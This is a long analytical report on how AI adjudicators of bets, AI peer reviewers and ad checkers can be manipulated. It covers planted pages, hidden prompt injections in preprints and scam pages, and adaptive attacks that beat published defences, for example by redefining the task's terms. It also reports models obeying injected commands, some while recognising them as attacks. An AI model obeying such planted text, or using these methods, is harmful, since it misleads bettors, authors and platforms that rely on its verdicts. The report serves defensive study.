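| Both | 70% | $2,500 | $6,500 |

Each side again does better by planting, whatever the other does, but only the No side loses when both plant. The Yes side ends up with $2,500 instead of $1,000. The No side, which was right, pays for that gain and for the $1,000 wasted on planting.

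Before the event, however, neither side knows whether it will be right. If the chances are even, each side can expect $5,000 on average if neither plants and $4,500 if both do. A side that plants alone can expect $6,950, and its honest opponent $2,550. At that stage the bet is a prisoner's dilemma, and both sides would gain from an enforceable rule against planting. A promise alone would fail once the result was known, because the losing side would then have reason to break it.

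Real markets have many traders on each side, and anyone who plants a page pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone who made the same bet. In this example, a Yes trader acting alone would need more than 1,250 contracts to profit from raising the chance of a false verdict from 10 to 50 percent. A No trader would need more than 2,500 to profit from countering those pages, because the reply raises the chance of a correct verdict by only 20 percentage points. With these numbers, one fairly large bettor could profit from planting pages in a market where no single opponent had enough money at stake to make a reply worthwhile.

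### Planting a page to win a bet

None of the cases described here is a documented instance of someone planting a page, an article or an encyclopedia entry to win a bet that an AI adjudicator would settle. Germain wanted a story, the clinics wanted customers, and the Pravda network promotes a government's view of a war. In the missile market of March 2026, somebody forged evidence for a bet by doctoring Emanuel Fabian's email, but UMA's token holders were to decide that dispute. The person who altered the war map at Myrnohrad changed the named source itself rather than planting a page.

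That is weak evidence of safety, because Delphi launched only in April 2026 and a successful planted page might look like an ordinary mistake, such as the wrong verdict on Glen Powell. A losing trader would have to check who wrote each source, and when, to find out whether someone had planted one.

The betting companies have also spread false claims. Axios' *Prediction markets have a fake news problem* reports that Polymarket's X account attributed a made-up quote to Jeff Bezos, and that Kalshi's wrongly suggested that the United States and Denmark were in "technical talks" about buying Greenland. Kalshi deleted its post after Denmark clarified that the talks were about Arctic security. Both companies have also given "affiliate badges" to influencers on X, including fake sports insiders who spread false or satirical news. Axios attributes this to a pursuit of attention and does not accuse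 anyone of trying to fix a bet. But an adjudicator that searched for news of a Greenland deal before Kalshi deleted the post could have found a false report from a federally regulated exchange.

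## Instructions hidden in what AI reviewers read

Someone who wants a favourable verdict can command the AI reviewer to approve instead of planting false evidence. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that scientists had hidden requests for praise in 17 of their own preprints, which are manuscripts posted online before peer review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. The requests were one to three sentences long, in white text or tiny type. Some asked the reviewer to be positive or to leave out weaknesses, and one specified the reasons to give for recommending the paper.

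The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* (2025) dates Nikkei's report to 1 July. Ten days later, *Nature* reported 18 such preprints that it had found independently, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. *Nature* probably counted every author's institution, while Nikkei counted only those of the lead authors. The two sets may overlap, so the total is between 18 and 35 papers.

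One co-author, at the South Korean university KAIST, called the request inappropriate and said the authors would withdraw the paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Another, at Waseda University in Japan, defended the practice as a check on "lazy reviewers" who use AI although many conferences forbid it. This is a weak defence, because a request for praise benefits the author if it works and does nothing to expose the reviewer. In a 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), ICML's organisers called hidden requests for a favourable review misconduct, but accepted hidden text meant to detect AI reviewers. Their reviewers were not allowed to use AI, but the organisers said this did not excuse the requests, just as it is still wrong to bribe a reviewer who is not supposed to take bribes. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICLR, another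 large machine-learning conference, classed hidden instructions as research misconduct in its 2026 policy.

Adding a hidden instruction takes almost no effort, so the threat of punishment has to deter people. That threat may work on scientists, who put their names on their papers and can lose a publication and their reputation, but it may work less well on a bettor who publishes a page anonymously.

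Nikkei did not report that the requests had succeeded. *Nature* said it was unclear how often AI reviewers act on such text, according to Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure favourable reviews*. Early tests suggested that authors had little to gain. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a small trial with two papers, in which the model gave average ratings of 8.3 and 8 without hidden text. With hidden text, it still listed weaknesses. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) found that hidden requests made no difference when the user had explicitly asked for criticism.

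### Traps for reviewers who use AI

In 2026 ICML's organisers hid their own instructions in every submission, using a method described in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added an instruction, invisible to a human reader, to include both in the review. The chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a review that contained both phrases had almost certainly come from a model. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most of the leading models followed the instruction more than 80 percent of the time.

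The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1 percent of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. A person checked each review. ICML then rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of submissions, because the reviewer responsible for each had broken the agreement. There were probably more violations, since the method became public early in the review period and reviewers could remove the hidden text or rewrite the review.

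These reviews show that hidden commands can work on AI tools in ordinary use and on a large scale. But the commands were only to write two harmless phrases, and ICML did not test whether a command could change a score.

NeurIPS, a third machine-learning conference, used a similar trap later in 2026, and it misled at least one reviewer. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, found hidden text in a paper he was reviewing and initially rejected the paper because he thought its authors had put the text there. He withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). An AI adjudicator could make the same mistake. If it discarded every page that contained a command, a dishonest bettor could make it discard a true news report by posting a command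 in the comments.

### A scam page written for an advertisement checker

Advertising companies use AI to screen out scams, which gives scammers a reason to write instructions for that AI. In December 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported what it believes was the first real example. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes the page, which advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page's code contained 24 attempts to make an AI checker approve the advertisement, some claiming that a compliance team had already validated the content. The scammer hid and disguised these commands in many ways, so that some might reach the model if a filter removed the others.

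Unit 42 calls this a "bypass" in a heading, but says it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed advertisement checker. The page therefore shows only that a scammer thought the attack was worth trying.

Getting past AI moderation made up 9.5 percent of the attacker aims that Unit 42 identified, behind irrelevant output at 28.6 percent and data destruction at 14.2 percent. Unit 42 gives no total, so the number of moderation cases could be small. Its other examples include a personal website with a hidden instruction to rate a job candidate as extremely qualified, and a site posing as a betting company's official Indian page, with footer text recommending the site as the only trusted source. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such pages, so it has an interest in making the threat look serious, though anyone can check the examples.

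### How common such commands are

Two surveys in April 2026 searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for prompt injections. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) used a list of typical phrases to find possible cases, Google's Gemini model to judge their purpose, and people to check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection. The genuine commands included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, and businesses promoting themselves to AI assistants. A smaller number were attempts to steal data or delete files.

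Google found little sophistication in the hidden instructions, and thought many of the people who wrote them were experimenting or joking. It also found that the malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but published no counts with that figure. That category covers theft and destruction. Google has a separate category for commands meant to win a better ranking or recommendation, which are closer to an attack on an adjudicator.

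In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 archive and confirmed commands on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 commands on 11,722 pages. Most of the commands were invisible to human visitors, and 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of them. The most common aim was to make a model produce nonsense. Another large group tried to protect personal data or copyright. Only 502 commands tried to force a positive review, and 48 promoted a job candidate. The researchers also listed the kinds of AI system that the commands seemed to target, from search engines to hiring software, but none that settles bets or payments.

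Both surveys may have missed the commands most relevant to a bet. They searched for known phrases, so they could miss new wording, as well as commands that a website shows only to AI agents. A monthly archive is also much more likely to capture a command that stays online for a year than one that a bettor removes after two days. Khodayari and colleagues found some of the affected pages in an archive from a year earlier, and about two thirds of those already contained a command.

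They then tested 100 of the commands on 13 models. Each model had to summarise the page containing the command, in four formats, and the researchers checked whether it obeyed the command instead. The models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent. The rate was 4.2 percent for small models and 0.6 percent for closed commercial ones, tested without the extra safeguards a finished product might have. In six cases a model recognised the command as an attack and obeyed it anyway.

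Models followed the hidden instructions in 3.9 percent of runs when they received the page as plain text, but in only 1.1 percent when they received its HTML code, which can show that a passage is invisible to human readers. Some of the difference arose because the smaller models could not handle long HTML pages and produced no usable answer. The result still matters for adjudicators, because Chainlink's system reasons from the text of pages and Kota's from extracted highlights, and either could leave out the evidence that someone had hidden a passage.

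### Success rates in public competitions

Researchers have measured attacks on agents and on AI judges since at least 2024. *DICE* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentDojo, from 2024, as a test environment for agents that read untrusted material through their tools. JudgeDeceiver, from the same year, is an attack that makes a model choose the attacker's answer from several candidates. Both used models that are now old, and attackers and defenders have since had time to adapt to each other.

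*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 leading models. The 41 scenarios had the models use software tools, write code or operate a computer. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and left no sign of it in its final answer to the user. Of 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2 percent. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since released stronger models, so these rates are a poor guide to the newest ones. A product with different safeguards could do better or worse.

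The organisers published 95 attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen but on none of the closed models. Attacks tested on an open substitute may therefore fail against a closed judge, which is somewhat reassuring for platforms that use one. But these 95 cannot show how often attacks transfer from open to closed models, because the organisers chose them for failing to transfer.

The security company Gray Swan holds a recurring competition of this kind with British and American government bodies and several AI developers. Five rounds ran between January and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan has also announced a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on "production agent harnesses", the software that surrounds a model in a real product. The contest should give better evidence about deployed systems, because a harness can include filters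 and limits that the model lacks.

### A 1 percent rate over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63 percent. At the competition's lowest success rate, 0.5 percent, the chance is 39 percent, and at its highest, 8.5 percent, success is almost certain. Participants in the competition made an average of 586 attempts each and succeeded about 19 times.

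The calculation fits the advertisement scam well. A scammer can submit the same offer again from a new account with different hidden text, loses little when the checker refuses it, and needs only one approval. The calculation fits a bet less well, because attempts to change one verdict are not independent. They all involve the same question, model and genuine evidence, so whatever made the first command fail will often make the next one fail too. An average of 1 percent can also hide large differences between verdicts. The table gives three hypothetical cases with the same average and shows the share of verdicts that the attacker could change at least once.

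| How easily commands change the verdicts | 1 attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every verdict changes 1% of the time | 1% | 63% |
| One verdict in 10 changes 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 10% |
| One verdict in 100 always changes, the rest never | 1% | 1% |

In the last case, repeated attempts don't help an attacker change a verdict chosen at random. But if the judge is published, the attacker can test attacks on it beforehand, find the one verdict in 100 that always changes, and bet only on that one. The differences between verdicts therefore protect most markets, but the platform can still lose money.

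An adjudicator may also run only once, which gives the attacker a single attempt. Putting more commands in the pages does not add attempts. Li and colleagues repeated a hidden request up to nine times within a single paper and found no consistent gain over one copy. Repetition also makes the manipulation easier for a filter to detect.

Some adjudicators run more than once. If UMA's bot has no acceptable answer, it waits five minutes and starts again, so someone who changed a planted page between runs could have it read 100 times in a little over eight hours. However, the bot also checks its answer against the market price, and it only makes recommendations. An appeal on GenLayer also gets the page read again, but each appeal requires a bond and a larger panel.

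A hidden command that works only 1 percent of the time can be worth trying once if the contracts are cheap enough. The $119 bet on the Paris weather needed only a 0.6 percent chance of success to break even, before expenses and punishment, so such a command would have been profitable on average in a similar market with an AI judge. At 2 cents per contract, a single attempt would lose money on average, as it would in most markets.

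### Changing a verdict

Most of these rates don't measure wrong verdicts. The competition counted harmful actions such as leaking data or making payments, and Khodayari and colleagues counted models that abandoned a summary. Developers train models to refuse harmful actions, and a monitoring program can look for an unexpected payment. A false Yes from an adjudicator is an ordinary answer in the expected format, with no obvious feature that would trigger a refusal or an alert. ICML's compliance rate of more than 80 percent suggests that models obey much more readily when a request looks harmless, though the models and tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

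Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, surveyed the research on models that judge other material. They examined 863 works and selected 45. They found "significant vulnerabilities" in such judges, and noted that earlier surveys had mostly treated security briefly or not at all. They describe a judge with the formula

$$R = P_\theta(X_n, C),$$

where $X_n$ stands for the $n$ items under judgement, $C$ for the instructions and criteria, $P_\theta$ for the model and $R$ for its verdict. An injected command is part of $X_n$, but the attacker wants the model to treat it as part of $C$. JudgeDeceiver works this way when it makes a judge select a particular answer. In the same notation, an AI adjudicator's web pages belong to $X_n$ and the market's rules to $C$. Research on judges that compare answers is therefore relevant to adjudicators, but it doesn't measure how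 well a command competes with genuine news reports.

Some systems use one model to extract facts from documents and another to decide, so a hidden command may also take effect before the deciding model runs. Dong and colleagues point out that an injection could make the first model change a fact or omit a condition. The second model could then work correctly from wrong information, so testing it alone would not reveal the problem.

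Peer review provides the most direct measurements of how planted text changes an AI's judgement, but the early results disagree. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that a widely reported hidden request raised the average rating of 1,441 papers by only about 0.35 points, to 7.21. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, generated about 1,000 reviews and found that very simple requests could bring acceptance up to 100 percent. But many of the models recommended acceptance more than 95 percent of the time without any request, so a request could raise their acceptance rates only slightly.

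Li and colleagues avoided this problem by looking separately at papers that a model had first scored below 8 out of 10. They gave 898 conference papers to 12 models, with and without a single hidden request for a positive review. They hid the request with a doctored font, so that a person saw an innocent notice where the software read the request. They tested no defences. The table shows how often the request raised a low score to 8 or more, which they treat as good enough for acceptance.

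| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3% | 71.3% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% | 47.4% | 25.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The choice of model mattered more than its age. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from May 2026, was the newest model in the test and one of the easiest to manipulate, while Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, was among the hardest. The Gemini models gave most papers at least 8 even without the request. Gemini 3 Flash scored only 13.3 percent of the ICLR 2025 papers below 8, so the request raised about 8 percent of all the papers to that score or higher. A bettor would care more about the success rate among the papers that first scored below 8, which is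 higher, because a hidden instruction is useful only when the verdict would otherwise be unfavourable.

A review score is easier to change than a factual verdict, which is a reason to expect hidden instructions to succeed less often with adjudicators. Raising a 7 to an 8 requires only a little more generosity, whereas an adjudicator would have to answer Yes when its sources support No. But an attacker who tested requests beforehand would use the most effective one, while the main test used one fixed request at the beginning of each paper. When the researchers varied the request on Gemini 3 Flash, placing it at the end raised 87 percent of low ICLR 2023 scores to at least 8, and the most effective wording controlled the result almost completely.

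The low rates for GPT-5.4 may likewise reflect the request used. It resembled requests that newspapers had published a year earlier, which developers could easily have trained the model to ignore. Commands worked far better against the same model in Wang and colleagues' fact-checking tests, where it lost most of its accuracy when it judged claims directly.

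## Defences inside the agent: separating instructions from data and voting across pages

A model that resists hidden commands on one task may follow them on another, so developers add further defences. They can train the model to treat page text as data, fix the agent's plan before it reads any page, or have it answer from each page separately and take a vote among the answers. Training and fixed plans protect against hidden commands, while voting can also protect against planted evidence if most of the pages are genuine.

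### Marking, training and filters

The simplest defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting puts markers around outside text so that the model can tell it from its instructions. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so an adjudicator would see the market's question again below the weather page. For a more lasting effect, developers can train the model on documents that contain injected commands until it carries out the user's task and ignores the commands. A filter is a separate, usually smaller model that checks each page before the agent reads it and blocks any that seem to contain a command.

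Most of these methods did well in their developers' own tests, which typically used a fixed list of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt. Its main attack on injection defences was a program that wrote a command, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the score to write a better one. The table shows how often this program succeeded.

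| Defence | Type | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking | above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeating the request | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| PromptGuard, Protect AI, Model Armor | Filters | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| MELON | Second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and sandwiching had let through as little as 1 percent of fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2 percent. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise. If the agent takes the same actions again, MELON attributes them to the page. Attackers who knew this added a line telling the model to ignore the command when summarising. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants beat the defences in all of a selected group of scenarios, while the attack program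 succeeded in 69 percent of them.

The attack on another defence, Data Sentinel, is the most relevant to adjudicators. Data Sentinel, a form of known-answer detection, flags a page if reading it stops a model from repeating a secret key. The successful attack text redefined the terms of the task instead of telling the model to abandon it, so a model asked to judge the mood of a message sorted messages into spam and normal. On a page about the weather in Los Angeles, the equivalent might be a note that "precipitation" includes morning dew, which a filter looking for commands could easily miss.

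Nasr and colleagues set no limit on computing power, because they were testing whether each defence could fail, not how much an attack would cost. Their percentages are therefore little help in estimating $C$ in the condition for a profitable attack, $pG > C + qF$. Nasr and colleagues think filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers. Such attackers are common, since most of the commands that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web followed a few templates.

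Newer models are harder to attack, but capable attackers can still succeed. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1 percent of attacks reused from Gray Swan's public competition worked on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, then built a stronger attacker from teams of AI agents that try commands on the target, share notes and study each other's best attempts. In each of 100 invented scenarios, the attacker had to make the target take one random, harmless action that the user hadn't asked for. All the tested models resisted much less as the attacker became more capable, and even the most robust obeyed some commands from its strongest versions.

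This test is more informative about adjudicators than most because its goals are harmless, and a false Yes looks harmless too. Open models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had remarkably low resistance. That is a problem for Delphi's verifiable route, which needs an open model.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 working as a coding agent. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, the rates would have been about 38 percent with ten attempts and 99 percent with a hundred. The actual rates were lower, so some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others.

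Some developers now run adaptive tests themselves. *MINE* (2026) describes a filter that removes suspicious passages and keeps the rest of the page. An attacker who knew its design succeeded 4.8 percent of the time on one set of questions and 23.2 percent on another. *RAISED* (2026) tests a new training method against an adaptive attack, which mostly made no progress. The paper doesn't count this as evidence for the method, since a better attack might succeed.

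*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but ordinary program code that checked each answer before delivery let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. A developer can write such code because the secret is known in advance, whereas checking for a false Yes in the same way would require already knowing the right answer.

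### Fixing the plan before reading

A developer can also keep injected commands away from the part of the agent that decides what to do, as in CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how it works. A planner model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A second, quarantined model reads the outside text and returns values, such as a date or a yes, but cannot give the planner instructions. An interpreter runs the program, labels every value with its source and who may read it, and checks those labels against a policy before each action.

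For the $2,000 translation contract, the planner might write this program:

```
page = fetch(project_page)
done = ask_reader("Are all twelve chapters delivered?", page)
if done: pay(translator, 2000)
else:    refund(publisher, 2000)
```

Suppose the dishonest translator hides a command on the page to pay $20,000, or to email the publisher's files to a stranger. The command never reaches the planner. The contract fixes the amount and the recipient, and the program has no step that sends an email. If the program had taken the recipient's address from the page, the interpreter would have labelled it untrusted, and the policy could have blocked the payment. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case, in which an email address taken from outside text keeps its untrusted label throughout the program. A fixed plan would also stop one page from redirecting an adjudicator's later searches,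 as a model given injected instructions could do in Greshake and colleagues' tests.

CaMeL does not protect the value of `done`, however. If the page falsely lists twelve chapters, the quarantined reader correctly reports what is on the page, the program follows its plan and pays the translator, and the publisher loses $2,000. A hidden command to answer "true" could have the same effect.

A stricter policy would not help. *The LLMbda Calculus* proves that changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value that counts as trusted. But an adjudicator's verdict has to depend on the page it reads, so the verdict can never count as trusted, and a policy that forbade payments based on untrusted values would block every payment. The developer therefore has to exempt the verdict, which is the only value an attacker needs to change.

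CaMeL thus limits the translator's gain to the sum in the contract, but it does not reduce a bettor's gain, because a bettor wants only the verdict.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in the AgentDojo test under attack, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. It stopped every injection of the kinds it was designed to stop. It needs no access to the model's weights, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, so it could work with hosted models. But the planner hasn't read the pages, so it can't order another search when two of them conflict unless its program already provides for one.

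Narisetty and colleagues warn that developers have tested such designs mostly on fixed attacks, the same method that once made filters look strong. They ran a small adaptive test on Progent, a related system that restricts each use of a tool. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time. The adaptive attack was probably not very good, since it did worse than the fixed ones, and the researchers call the result one small data point on a weak model.

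*Cordon-MAS* (2026) applies similar controls to planted evidence by converting each page into structured claims before any agent can act on it. This removes hidden commands and persuasive wording. But a forged report of 0.02 inches of rain would still be false after conversion, and the system would need other pages to contradict it.

### One vote per page

In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe RobustRAG, in which the model reads each page alone and either answers from that page or replies that it doesn't know. The system then combines the answers, which is difficult for free text, but for Yes or No a majority vote is enough. A malicious page controls only its own vote, whether it contains a false report, a command or a persuasive argument, and can't affect how the model reads the other pages. In Kota's system it could, because each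 model reads all the evidence together.

Suppose that the leading answer has $a$ votes and the other answer has $b$, so the margin is $m = a - b$. An attacker does the most damage by replacing a page that supports the leading answer with one that opposes it. Then $a$ falls by one, $b$ rises by one and the margin falls by two. Replacing a page that gave no answer reduces the margin by only one. After $k$ replacements the margin is at least $m - 2k$, so the verdict is sure to survive if

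$$m > 2k.$$

If ten pages split eight to two, the margin is six. The verdict survives two replacements but not three.

| Pages replaced | Votes for the true answer | Votes for the false answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | Correct |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | Correct |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | Correct |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | False |

A platform sees only the votes after any attack, but it can use the same rule in reverse. If the votes split eight to two, the original pages must also have favoured the winning answer unless an attacker replaced at least three of them.

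Xiang and colleagues mainly consider an attacker who adds pages, which push the lowest-ranked ones out of the top ten. They count the votes of the original pages that remain and require a margin larger than the number of added pages. Suppose eight of the original ten pages support the true answer and two oppose it. If three added pages push out three of the eight, the remaining vote is five to two, and the margin of three is too small. If they push out both opposing pages and one of the eight, the vote is seven to zero and the verdict is safe.

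The guarantee doesn't depend on what the malicious pages contain, so a cleverer attacker can't get round it, as happened with the filters. In a test on 100 multiple-choice questions with ten pages each, the small model Mistral-7B answered 81 percent correctly. On 71 percent of the questions, its answer would have stayed correct whatever one added page contained. The guarantee covered a smaller share of short-answer questions, and none once half the pages were malicious.

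Reading pages separately took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long. It also fails when no single page contains the whole answer. Kota's question about Medicaid, for example, required the model to combine several facts. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones, but that would create the narrower searches that the Fact2Fiction attack predicts.

Later systems still need an honest majority or something close to it. *RAGSentinel* (2026) looks for planted pages using a model's internal representations of them, and its guarantee assumes that most pages are honest. *PRA-RAG* (2026) limits how far planted passages can shift the meaning of the combined evidence, but even a small shift might turn a No into a Yes in a close case.

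### When the search returns mostly planted pages

The margin rule protects a verdict only if the search returns enough genuine pages. In He and colleagues' experiment, planted texts equal to 1 percent of the genuine ones made up about 65 percent of what DEFAME retrieved. At that rate, an adjudicator that reads ten pages would read six or seven planted ones. The true answer would lose the vote by at least six to four, even if every genuine page supported it.

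InFact retrieved far fewer planted texts, about 25 percent of the total, but the attack still reversed 46 percent of its verdicts. InFact doesn't take a vote among pages, so a vote might have done better. But a vote can also fail, because many genuine pages don't answer the exact question. If three of ten pages are planted, five give no answer and two support the truth, the false answer wins three to two.

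The system can count votes more strictly by giving each text only one vote, even if it comes up in several searches. A limit of one vote per owner would help more. If a bettor owns six of the ten pages and four independent publishers own the rest, the false answer loses by four to one instead of winning by six to four. But the system would have to recognise the owner, and a bettor can register six websites under six names. The system should also count five newspapers that reprint the same agency report as one source, which would leave the true answer with fewer votes.

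*ShieldRAG* (2026) searches again for evidence on each candidate answer before choosing one. This should expose a false answer that only the original page supports. An attacker who expects the second search can plant pages for it too, much as Fact2Fiction does for a fact-checker's sub-questions.

### Weighting sources by reliability

A system can give more weight to pages that are harder to plant. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses search rank for this, because search engines have spent decades fighting manipulation. The model first answers from each page alone. The system then looks for the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict one another, and gives that group to the model for a final answer. If two groups are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages, so in a five-to-five tie between Yes and No, the side with the top page would win.

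The larger version of this defence draws samples from 50 pages and favours the higher-ranked ones. A malicious page ended up in the final group for 61.4 percent of questions when it ranked first, 12.3 percent when it ranked 25th and 0.8 percent when it ranked last. This protects well-covered subjects, where first place is hard to win, but it would have done much less against Thomas Germain's page about hot dogs, which had no competition.

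The final step also adds a weakness that a plain vote doesn't have. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a page could lead the model to a harmless answer when read alone and a harmful one when read alongside others.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, instead estimate how often each source is right. Their system asks every source many test questions and takes a vote on each question, at first weighting all sources equally. It then scores each source by how often its answers match the winning ones, leaving out questions the source didn't answer. These scores become the weights for the next round of votes, and the process repeats until the scores settle. In one example, two sources wrongly dated a television series to November 2018 and one correctly gave November 2017. A plain vote chose 2018, but the weighted vote chose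 2017 because the system estimated the correct source's reliability at 0.89 and the others' at 0.26 and 0.32.

If a source is right with probability $w$ and there are only two possible answers, their formula gives it a weight of $2w - 1$. A news agency that is right 90 percent of the time gets 0.8, a blog that is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.2, and a source that is right half the time gets 0. The margin rule still applies, with weights in place of votes, so the verdict stays the same if the margin is more than twice the total weight of the replaced sources.

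Suppose that the agency and two such blogs support No, and a third blog supports Yes. The margin is $0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 - 0.2 = 1.0$. If an attacker switches both No blogs to Yes, the margin falls by 0.8 and No still wins. If the attacker switches only the agency's story, the margin falls by 1.6 and Yes wins. Weighting makes cheap websites nearly useless to a bettor, but it also lets one trusted source decide the outcome. The Institute for the Study of War would presumably have received a high weight, which would still have applied to its map on the night of the false patch at Myrnohrad.

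Hwang and colleagues recognise this danger. Their weights need periodic updates, so a hacked account would keep its good score for some time. A bettor could also earn a good score by publishing accurate reports for months before a single lie, though this would make planting evidence slower and more expensive.

Their method is also less accurate when few other sources cover a claim. When they estimated the reliability of three real sources, it judged the claims of two politicians correctly 93 to 95 percent of the time, but those of an account posting breaking news only 80 percent of the time. They attribute the difference to a lack of other reports on recent events. In a niche market, planted sites could earn good reliability scores by confirming one another's stories.

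### When the truth is on one page

Voting across pages puts the first outlet to report something at a disadvantage. If Emanuel Fabian's article had been the only page about the missile outside Beit Shemesh, and the other nine pages contained no answer, the vote would have been one to zero, and a single planted denial would have tied it. Corrections are at a similar disadvantage. When the *New York Times* raised its audience figure for the 2025 Oscars, pages that had copied the lower figure could have outvoted the newspaper's own update.

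Weighting sources by reliability would help Fabian, who writes for an established newspaper, more than a local reporter with no track record. But an unweighted vote can't distinguish a lone true report from a lone false one, such as Germain's claim to be a hot-dog champion.

A cautious platform could refuse to give a verdict unless one answer led by at least three votes, which would protect against the replacement of any one page. In many niche markets, no answer would ever have that lead. The rule would also make it easier to prevent a correct verdict. If ten pages split eight to two, an attacker would need to replace five pages to get a false verdict, up from four without the rule, but only two to prevent any verdict, down from three. A party to a contract that refunds the money when there is no verdict would choose the attack that needs fewer pages.

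## Defences around the agent: proof of source, delay, appeal and law

A platform can also make deception less profitable without changing its AI adjudicator. An attack is profitable when $n(p - \pi) > K + qF$, so the platform can raise the cost of tampering $K$, limit the number of contracts $n$ a bettor may hold, or increase the expected penalty $qF$. Most of these measures would work just as well with a human judge.

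### Proving which site served a page

Anyone can forge a screenshot, as somebody did with Emanuel Fabian's email. TLS, the protocol behind the "s" in "https", protects a page as it travels between the website and the reader, but it doesn't let the reader prove to anyone else what the page said. The reader's computer and the website's server share a secret key for the session, which a dishonest reader can use to forge a transcript that looks genuine.

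*DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) adds a witness to the connection between the reader and the server. The reader and the witness set up the connection together, and each holds only part of the key that authenticates the data. To the server, this looks like an ordinary connection. The reader receives the page and commits to its exact contents before the witness releases the missing part of the key, so the reader gets the full key too late to forge the page. In the paper's tests, the set-up and the request together took about five seconds.

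A reader may reveal only part of the page, and so could quote it out of context. On a weather page, "0.02 inches" might come from the forecast rather than the day's record. DECO therefore has the reader prove where in the page's structure the passage appears.

TLSNotary, an open project from a research lab of the Ethereum Foundation, works in a similar way. The project's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) explains that the witness has to be online during the session, because nobody can add one afterwards. A blockchain contract can't take part in a session, so a "notary" takes part on its behalf and signs a statement. Anyone relying on the statement has to trust that the notary and the reader did not invent the session together. A platform can reduce this risk by requiring several independent notaries to agree, or by using notaries who lose a deposit if they cheat.

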